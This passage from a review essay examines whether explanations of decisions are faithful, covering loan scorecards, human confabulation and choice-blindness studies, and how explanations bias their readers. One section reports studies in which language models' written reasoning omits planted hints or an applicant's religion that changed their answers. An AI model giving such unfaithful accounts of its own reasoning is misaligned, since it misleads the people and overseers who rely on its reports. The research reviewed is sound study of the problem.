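Suppose a lender explains its scorecard with a stand-in that leaves out only the postcode penalty. One applicant in ten has that penalty, and suppose a fifth of them would score between 500 and 519 without it. The stand-in then gives the wrong decision for only 2% of applicants. A 98% match might well satisfy an engineer who wants a general idea of how the system works. Yet all the errors concern people from the penalised postcodes whom the lender refused but who would pass under the stand-in. One of them is the applicant with 485 points, who scores 505 on the stand-in. A note saying that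 the explanation is simplified would not help this applicant much unless it also mentioned the postcode.

### Conditions for a helpful bias

A lender could cite any of these arguments to defend a letter that leaves out the postcode, but they give the lender little support. Accepting bias in return for lower variance makes sense when data are scarce, but the lender has the complete calculation. The variance argument is more relevant to programs that estimate feature attributions from a random sample of cases, because their results vary from one sample to the next. It also applies to outsiders who try to work out a lender's policy from a few letters.

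Scarce data can be a drawback for the bonus rule. The rule's main attraction is speed, which matters to someone who has to act soon, can tolerate some mistakes and will receive more evidence to correct them. A doctor who keeps getting test results may be in that position, but an applicant typically gets only one letter.

How much error an applicant can tolerate depends on what they want to do. A rough account of the scorecard can be enough for deciding whether to pay down debt before applying again, but an applicant deciding whether to challenge the refusal may need to know about the 20 points for the postcode. A loan officer who knows that the letters list only the two largest penalties can allow for the missing ones, but the applicant can do so only if the lender discloses that rule.

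## Explanations made up after the decision, by people and by language models

A refusal letter that mentions only the applicant's missed payments and debt is incomplete, but both did lower the applicant's score. An explanation can also cite only reasons that played no part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer unknowingly turns someone down because of their accent, and sincerely tells them that their job history looked unstable. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means inventing a reason without intending to deceive.

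### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by were shown four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

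In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Learning a related pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20% on average across eight questions. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

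People also claimed influences that did not exist. Students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact of the extract, but the average impact was almost the same without it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice infer a plausible cause, as an outsider would. The students who had not read about the crib predicted nearly the same effect that the others reported. On this theory, people explain themselves correctly only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

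The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An influence on a group may not have affected every member. If the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for that half.

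*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. Introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process, and the position of the stockings is a cause of that process, not part of it. A shopper could correctly report comparing the pairs and liking the last one best without knowing why it seemed best. This is a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who asks why a loan officer refused them, because they also want to know whether their accent influenced the decision.

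### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when an individual invents reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

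Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion is counted. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. Some participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices.

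That similarity led Johansson and colleagues to raise the possibility that people normally invent their explanations, and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. Their experiment shows only that invented explanations can pass for true ones, and most explanations may still be true. In some switched trials, participants gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, for example praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. They must have been remembering something true about their decision.

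Later experiments found very different detection rates. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in Singapore. Participants immediately reported 16.9% of 160 switches, but 75% of participants had mentioned a switch by the time the researchers had asked about general problems with the task. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* also describes a large gap between immediate and eventual detection.

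Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They ran two computer experiments, one with 41 people and colour photographs of various subjects, the other with 23 people and black-and-white images of faces. Afterwards they told participants about the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs.

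| Experiment | Switches | Reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 354 | 13% | 26% at most |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | 238 | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 328 | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 184 | 60% | 72% |

Participants' pupils also widened after a switch, even in trials where they said nothing. Pupils widen when people are surprised. Some participants said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Others assumed the switches were part of the experiment.

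Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the switches they did not report. Most of that figure comes from the colour photographs, where people later identified 83% of the unreported switches. With faces, which the original experiment used, they identified only 29%, and they also mistook some unswitched pairs for switched ones. Choice blindness therefore seems to be real but less common than the first experiment suggested.

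The new results still show people inventing reasons. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never reported a switch at the time, and eight of them later said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, even though they knew they had chosen the other one. Their explanations would have misled a listener whether or not they had noticed the switch.

### What people can report accurately

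*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary choices without any trick. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported.

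The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. People were less accurate when reporting their method, for example whether they had looked at only one attribute. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

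Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that an outsider with the same information should have done as well as the participants. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they described that participant's weights and method. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants apparently knew something about their own choices that observers could not work out.

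The conditions were favourable, because the nine attributes were on the screen and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The results are compatible with the stocking study, because the researchers did not examine whether people preferred the home on the right. A loan officer may likewise know quite well how much an applicant's income and debts affected a decision without knowing that the applicant's accent also affected it.

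### Whether invented reasons can be useful

People often come to believe the reasons they invent. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalising as starting from an action, working back to beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and then adopting them. Cushman argues that this is generally useful.

Making up a reason for an action afterwards can be useful, because people act from instinct, habit and social custom as well as from reasoning, and evolution, experience and culture have shaped these other sources of action. An infant that reaches a steep drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If it then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has explained its action falsely, but the belief is true and will help it plan. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction. The habit would be terrible if all actions came from either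 good reasoning or error. Someone who wanted a cookie from the kitchen but absent-mindedly walked into the living room would conclude that the cookies were in the living room.

The argument depends on how good the habit is. An experienced loan officer who hesitates over an application and then looks for a reason might discover a real sign of fraud, but if the hesitation came from prejudice, the officer could turn that prejudice into a rule.

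In a reply published with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalisation is rare and mostly affects choices between nearly equal options. They cite an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen one of two holiday destinations they liked equally. People's ratings of the destination they thought they had chosen rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Cushman says that women in Fiji who avoid certain foods while pregnant or nursing are following a custom and don't know the risks. Dahl and Waltzer reply that most of the women told interviewers the foods could harm their babies. But people may have attached that reason to the custom afterwards, as Cushman's theory would predict.

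The philosopher Jason D'Cruz accepts that some rationalisation extracts information from instinct and habit, but argues that another kind starts from wishful thinking. For example, a scientist whose research programme is criticised by colleagues may decide that the colleagues cannot understand such original ideas, and then persist until the programme fails. Whether rationalising is useful on average depends on how common each kind is. Cushman bases his claim that it is useful on an argument about evolution and does not count the good and bad results.

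Others think the benefit is social. According to Altay and Mercier (2020), the evidence suggests that rationalisations protect people's reputations and affect behaviour because others hold people to account, not because they improve reasoning. Sarnecka argues that rationalising sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, but that its main advantage is making people predictable and so more attractive as partners.

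These benefits go mainly to the person giving the explanation. A loan applicant gains nothing when an explanation protects the loan officer's reputation, and gains from the officer's made-up reason only if it happens to be true of the application.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Large language models can write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is with much the same method the stocking study used on shoppers. They add something to the question that should not affect the answer, check whether it does, and look for any mention of it in the written reasoning.

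An early test of this kind was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they put solved examples before each question and arranged the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the pattern, the model correctly explained that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box in soccer. When the pattern favoured "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of answers that followed a bias they had planted, and only one mentioned the bias.

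Later "reasoning models" receive extra training to work through problems at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two of them multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models changed their answer to the one in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

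These figures measure omissions from models' explanations, and a model that omits something has not always made up the rest. A model that changes its answer because of a hint may also have done some of the reasoning it writes down. Researchers have to look inside the model for direct evidence that it made up the process it describes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated that the sum was close to 92, while another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Such models learn from people's written explanations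 of arithmetic, which are full of that method. Much as in Nisbett and Wilson's theory, the model gave a widely shared account of how people add instead of reporting how it had computed this particular sum.

The problem extends beyond artificial hints. In the 2026 loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion even when religion had reversed its decision, so an applicant could receive a reasonable-sounding explanation about debts and income that omitted the deciding factor. All these results come from particular models and particular kinds of influence, so they do not show how often language models in general leave out what influenced their decisions.

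### The dispute over a double standard

If people also invent reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge might explain a decision by saying that the offender seemed remorseful and that the aim was to help them reform. People accept this kind of explanation, in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking how the judge's brain produced the decision.

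In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli develops this into a standard for AI. The standard draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without understanding its program. In Zerilli's view, an explanation of roughly this form that tracks the system's behaviour is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the system computes its answer.

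This standard still rules out some explanations. The model's claim that it used schoolbook addition passes in this instance, since that method also gives 95. The explanation of the Rooney sentence fails, because a model that judged the phrase by its meaning would give the same answer however the examples were arranged. Explanations of the loan decisions in Arcuschin and colleagues' study also fail when religion changes the decision and the explanation omits it.

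Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for some situations, with automated transport as one of their main concerns. After a crash, engineers need to know why a self-driving car's software missed the pedestrian. Learning that the car "believed" the road was clear is of little use. The cause matters especially if thousands of other cars run the same software, because they could make the same mistake. An individual driver's mistake is less likely to be repeated in this way.

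In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters (2022) questions whether people and machines are equally opaque. People who give a reason often try to act consistently with it afterwards. A loan officer who says that two missed payments are disqualifying will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with two missed payments, so the reason becomes a better guide to the officer's decisions even if it was partly invented. Peters argues that AI explanation systems do not adjust later decisions to match the reasons given, and that people may wrongly assume they do. This fits Altay and Mercier's point about accountability. A lender could add a check that compares new decisions with reasons already given, but a program that only produces explanations does not make that comparison.

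Morris and colleagues' results also count against the claim that people are as opaque as machines, at least for choices between options with clearly listed attributes. Even if the claim were true, it could be as much a reason to check loan officers more carefully as to expect less of machines. A lender that uses a scorecard can't use opacity as an excuse, because it can read the real reasons off the card.

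### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and wants a convenient test. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, since his blood might infect someone. They argue that methods such as SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot, so people affected by automated decisions should receive justifications instead.

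Babic and colleagues take an appeal court as their model. An appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what actually motivated the decision. Similarly, someone low in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether the ranking is fair, given how much each patient needs the organ and how likely each transplant is to succeed. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue that puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. The order of the patients is enough to show that the ranking needs a defence, however the program produced it.

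Under this proposal, nobody has to claim knowledge they lack. It also focuses on something that explanations can miss, because an unfair decision is still unfair when it is explained faithfully. But people cannot judge a decision without knowing what influenced it. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, an otherwise fair program reduces a patient's chance of an organ by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, but it also shows that someone had to find out about the car. An auditor with enough records could discover its influence, but only by thinking to compare patients by the cars they drive. Appeal courts have the same limit, and Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court.

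A decision needs a justification as well as an explanation, but the justification is a poor replacement for the explanation. The lender could sensibly justify refusing the applicant with 485 points by saying that lenders should be cautious about people with missed payments and debts. But the colleague across town had the same missed payments and debts and got the loan. The lender therefore also has to justify the postcode penalty, and people can only ask it to do so if they have a faithful explanation or a comparison of the two cases.

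### When an invented reason does harm

A single invented reason departs from fidelity, but it might be a slip. The experiments show a more regular pattern, in which shoppers left out the position of the stockings, language models usually left out the hint, and both gave reasons that seemed relevant to the question. An explainer who consistently replaces odd or embarrassing causes with respectable ones is biased by Kelly's definition, even if sincere, because the replacements depart systematically from a genuine norm.

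A made-up explanation can be harmless. Someone who only wants to check that 36 plus 59 is 95 can use the school method the model describes. But the explanation would mislead an engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes. If the rough estimate were too high, the model might answer 105, a mistake that forgetting to carry the 1 wouldn't produce.

The applicant whom the loan officer refused because of their accent is in the same position as the engineer. After hearing that their job history looked unstable, they might stay in a job they dislike for two years, apply to the same officer again and be refused again. They would also have seen no reason to complain about the first refusal.

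## How explanations bias the people who receive them

The loan officer's story about an unstable job history misled the applicant because it was false. A true explanation can also mislead if the reader draws the wrong conclusions. The reader may be an applicant with a refusal letter, or a professional who sees a machine's advice and the reasons for it before deciding. Researchers have mostly studied people in the professional's position, where they can count right and wrong decisions.

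### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked, people rated their understanding lower, because the attempt had shown them how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for plain facts and for procedures such as recipes. They suggested that the illusion arises partly because people can watch a device's parts move when it is in front of them, and they mistake what they can see for what they know.

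Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read feature attributions for single decisions. These people also felt they understood the system less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

This could happen to the applicant with 485 points. Suppose the lender sends a chart that compares the applicant with the average accepted applicant, so that missed payments count −45 and the postcode −18. The chart is correct, and the applicant may feel that they know how the lender decides. But the chart doesn't show that each missed payment lowers the score by 30 points, so the applicant couldn't work out the score of a friend who had missed only one.

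A better test of understanding is whether people can predict what a system will do. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave this test to 335 people online, using AI models that sorted wines, forests or people's incomes into two classes. One group saw only the five attributes of each case, such as a wine's alcohol content. A second group also saw how important each attribute was to the model's decision, and a third saw both its importance and the direction in which it pushed the decision. After practising with feedback, everyone predicted the model's decisions on new cases, and those who had seen explanations did so both with and without them.

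People who had practised with the explanations generally predicted better than those who had not, even after the researchers took the explanations away. However, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of several ways of reasoning, based on interviews with 20 students, and checked which one best fitted each person's answers. When the screen showed the explanation's bars and their directions, people added up the bars on each side and chose the larger total. That usually gives the right answer, because the bars are meant to add up to the model's output, but people can do it without knowing why a bar is long or short. Without the bars, this method fitted people's answers in only 32% to 65% of cases, depending on the data. The rest fitted a cruder method of watching a few attributes and ignoring the others, which people who had never seen an explanation also used.

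Explanations that showed importance without direction left more room for error. Between 22% and 35% of people seemed to ignore them. Another 3% to 7% misread the importance scores as facts about the wine. One student in the interviews had decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. The researchers inferred these percentages from 18 answers at a time, leaving out the roughly one person in seven whose answers looked random. They had already excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the public would probably do worse.

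Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results fit Rozenblit and Keil's suggestion about the cause of the illusion. Someone who can predict a decision while looking at the chart could easily mistake the information on the screen for their own knowledge. But the results don't measure the illusion directly, because the researchers did not ask people how well they thought they understood the models.

### How explaining a claim makes it more believable

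People also become more confident in a claim once they have explained why it might be true. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed the evidence for this in 1991. In one experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read a real patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done a specific thing, such as run for political office. Afterwards they rated that event as more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

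According to Koehler, the effect occurs because people have to treat a claim as true for a while to explain it. Meanwhile, they notice evidence that fits the claim and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and they don't fully return to their earlier view afterwards. Explaining why the opposite might be true tends to weaken the effect.

A loan officer who reads that an applicant is a bad risk "because of missed payments and debt" could likewise suppose that the advice is right and see how the reasons lead to it, without considering how a person with the same record might repay. However, participants in the studies Koehler reviewed had mostly constructed the explanations themselves, which takes more thought than reading one. The review therefore gives a reason to expect the effect from machine explanations, but no estimate of its size.

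### Reading one's own beliefs into an explanation

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) looked for confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs, in a European public employment agency. Counsellors there rate each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres saw a model's assessment, accepted or changed it, and rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5. In three of the centres, they also saw the six factors that contributed most to the model's assessment, according to SHAP.

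To find out what counsellors believed, the researchers identified the seven factors that best predicted the counsellors' final judgments, such as age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases where at least four of these factors were among the model's top six with cases where none were. In the centres that displayed the model's factors, this overlap raised confidence by 0.284 points more than it did in the other centres. Part of the difference seems to have arisen because explanations that did not match the counsellors' beliefs made them less confident.

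This is evidence from real decisions, but the effect is smaller and less certain than that figure suggests. It fell to 0.078 points when the comparison group also included cases with one shared factor, and to 0.028 when it included cases with up to two. The researchers assigned whole job centres to see explanations or not, but tested the result by shuffling individual cases, which greatly overstates the evidence from only six centres. Wan and colleagues reply that differences between the centres are unlikely to explain an effect that grows with the contrast in overlap.

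It is also unclear how much of the extra confidence was mistaken. If a counsellor and a well-tested model independently rely on the same factor, the agreement gives the counsellor some reason to be more confident. But the match can depend on which related inputs the model happens to include, because SHAP divides credit among them and adding another can push a factor out of the top six. A counsellor who reads that being over 56 raised a person's risk score may also mistake this fact about the model for proof that age keeps people out of work. Wan and colleagues did not report whether the more confident judgments were less accurate, so they showed that confidence shifted but not that the shift harmed anyone.

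This bias could lead to unfair treatment. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model predicts that two job candidates will perform equally well, one because of a PhD and the other because of an online course certificate. An employer who values PhDs more than online certificates will feel surer about the first candidate and hire them, although the predictions were the same.

The same tendency can make people reject good advice. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews cases where an explanation failed even though it was faithful and the model was accurate. In work on insurance fraud, for example, experts could come to doubt a correct prediction when they found its explanation counterintuitive. Such doubt is sometimes useful, since a surprising explanation may reveal a fault in the model, but it becomes a bias when people check only the explanations they dislike.

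### Picking up a machine's bias, or reversing it

A machine's advice can keep influencing people after they stop receiving it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested whether explanations protect people from a biased adviser. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from an AI assistant and the last 20 alone. When a man competed with a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the other half. Some participants also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

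The 294 people whose data passed the quality checks followed the advice about 70% of the time, and explanations did not significantly change that rate. Only eight mentioned noticing any systematic bias. Yet the explanations seem to have affected people's later choices. Those who had received recommendations without explanations shifted towards the sex the assistant had favoured, while those who had read explanations shifted towards the other sex.

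Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people dimly aware of the bias, so they overcompensated. They did not test this idea, and the awareness would have to be mostly unconscious, because few people reported any bias. The result also needs to be replicated, because it depends on pairs of candidates with equal total scores, which left 130 participants in four groups, and the interaction between explanation and bias accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how far people shifted.

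The explanations in this experiment were also false. The assistant chose between candidates in mixed pairs by sex alone, so a better education score would not have changed its recommendation. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a machine gives respectable reasons for a prejudiced choice, as the language model did in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications. An explanation that openly cited the candidate's sex might have had a quite different effect.

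### First impressions of a machine

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, such as the first figure someone hears. With an AI system, the starting point may be how well it performs on the first few cases. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw the system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. A 2020 experiment by Donald Honeycutt and colleagues found no effect of order on trust across several sessions.

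Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tried to resolve this question with two larger experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the area where an AI had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. The wrong boxes came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for a third.

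The order in which participants saw the AI's errors hardly affected their overall results. Their own boxes covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the correct area in the three groups, and their ratings of the AI were almost identical. The clearest effect was in difficult photographs where the AI was wrong. Participants who had seen most of the errors early relied slightly less on the AI in these photographs, and their boxes overlapped the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Perfectly corrected boxes would still have overlapped the AI's by about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes were partly right.

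In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the AI in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, the groups agreed with the AI equally often and each covered 78% of the correct area. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after an update.

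The results do not refute Nourani's, because the tasks differed. Nourani's participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the system. In the face task, the answer was in the photograph, however blurred, so people had less need to rely on their general impression of the AI. A loan officer can't see from the file whether an applicant will repay, so first impressions of the model advising them may matter more.

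Researchers have proposed many other biases that could affect people who read explanations. Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How cognitive biases affect XAI-Assisted decision-making*, reviewed 37 papers on the subject, which they selected from 285. They concluded that cognitive biases can influence how developers design explanations and distort how researchers evaluate them, and that an explanation may reduce some biases and worsen others. A map of this kind shows where to look for a problem, and the evidence behind each entry varies a good deal:

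| Bias | Possible effect on the reader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Overestimates how well they understand the system | Measured with AI explanations |
| Confidence through explaining | Believes a claim more after explaining it | Measured mainly with people's own explanations |
| Confirmation bias | Feels surer when the reasons match their beliefs | Measured in job centres, for confidence only |
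| Order effects | Judges the system by its first few cases | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Preference for length | Finds longer explanations more plausible | Measured, according to Bove and colleagues |
| Availability | Takes easily remembered examples as typical | Mostly conjecture from general psychology |
| Negativity bias | Gives bad news more weight than good news | Mostly conjecture from general psychology |

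### Following advice that is wrong

In experiments, explanations often made people more willing to accept a machine's advice, whatever its quality. Even explanations with no informative content can have this effect. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, because people who saw a bad reason would reject the advice.

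Whether greater acceptance helps depends on how often the machine is right. In this invented example, a loan officer chooses between approving and refusing. Explanations make the officer somewhat more likely to accept right advice and considerably more likely to accept wrong advice:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80% | 85% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 40% | 50% |
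| Correct decisions if the machine is right 80% of the time | 76% | 78% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right 60% of the time | 72% | 71% |

The officer has become worse at telling good advice from bad, but with these figures still makes better decisions if the machine is right more than two-thirds of the time. An experiment with a very accurate machine can therefore make explanations look helpful when they have only increased trust.

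To avoid this problem, some researchers use a machine that is about as accurate as the participants. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses one such experiment, in which people online received AI recommendations with no explanation or with one of three kinds of explanation. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall.

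Even a faithful explanation can do this damage, because the model it describes may be wrong. Suppose a model advises refusing a loan, and the explanation correctly attributes this advice to two missed payments. If the bank had recorded them by mistake, the explanation would be valuable, since the loan officer could check the records and approve the loan. But suppose the applicant did miss the payments, and the model gives them too much weight for seasonal workers, who often pay late in winter and catch up in summer. The reason still sounds sensible, and the officer may refuse a good applicant whom they would have approved without the explanation.

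A stronger feeling of understanding may be part of the cause. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP explanations. By design, the AI was right only half the time, so its advice was no better than tossing a coin. On average, each person changed one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

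People who felt they understood the AI's reasoning also tended to consider it competent (correlation 0.77) and to hold it responsible for the result (0.63). People with either attitude changed from right to wrong more often. But among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to a similar degree, those who felt they understood it changed from right to wrong less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also makes them more willing to leave the decision to the machine.

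Their data are only weak evidence of cause and effect. They randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's feelings of understanding, trust or responsibility. A person inclined to trust machines might score highly on all three and also change more answers. The correlation between simply receiving an explanation and changing right answers to wrong ones was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people.

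### When explanations reduce overreliance

Overreliance is not inevitable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people could save that work only by accepting the advice unchecked. To check an AI's reason for its answer on a reading test, for example, a person has to read the passage, and could then answer the question unaided.

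They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In harder mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when they received explanations than when they received only the AI's answer. This overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the task was difficult.

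This is good evidence against the view that people are too lazy or too trusting to use explanations. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because checking whether a route reaches the exit or hits a wall is much faster than finding a route. Few explanations of loan decisions are this easy to check. An applicant can check that they missed two payments, but not that the lender gave those payments the right weight or that nothing else affected the decision.

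Factory inspection may be more like the maze. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Workers who had AI advice with explanations had a median error rate one fifth that of workers who had the advice alone. The explanations may have helped so much because an inspector can look for the defect and see whether it is there.

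The kind of explanation also affects overreliance. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a diagnosis, led to 21% less overreliance than feature-importance scores. Counterfactuals give a clinician something specific to compare with the patient.

### Results across many experiments

The same team reached different conclusions about explanations in general in two large reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison. The team suggested that researchers pay less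 attention to explanations and more to how people and machines divide the work.

The newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as language models, and includes 420 papers. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. People with AI help again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone. This time, though, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

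The second result may mean that explanations in ordinary language are more useful than charts of feature scores. It may also reflect other differences between the experiments, such as better systems or easier tasks in those with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and they did not correct for testing many factors at once. An improvement over people alone also doesn't show that anyone got better at judging the advice, because people who more often follow a machine that outperforms them will improve even without understanding it.

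Whether a persuasive explanation helps or harms can depend on the task, as an experiment in the 2024 review illustrates. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at identifying fake hotel reviews and at identifying species of birds. With the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. With the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, apparently because they could tell when it was wrong. An explanation that persuaded everyone to accept all the advice would have raised the hotel review score from 69% to 73% and lowered the bird score from 90% to 73%.

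## Explanations that describe and explanations that persuade

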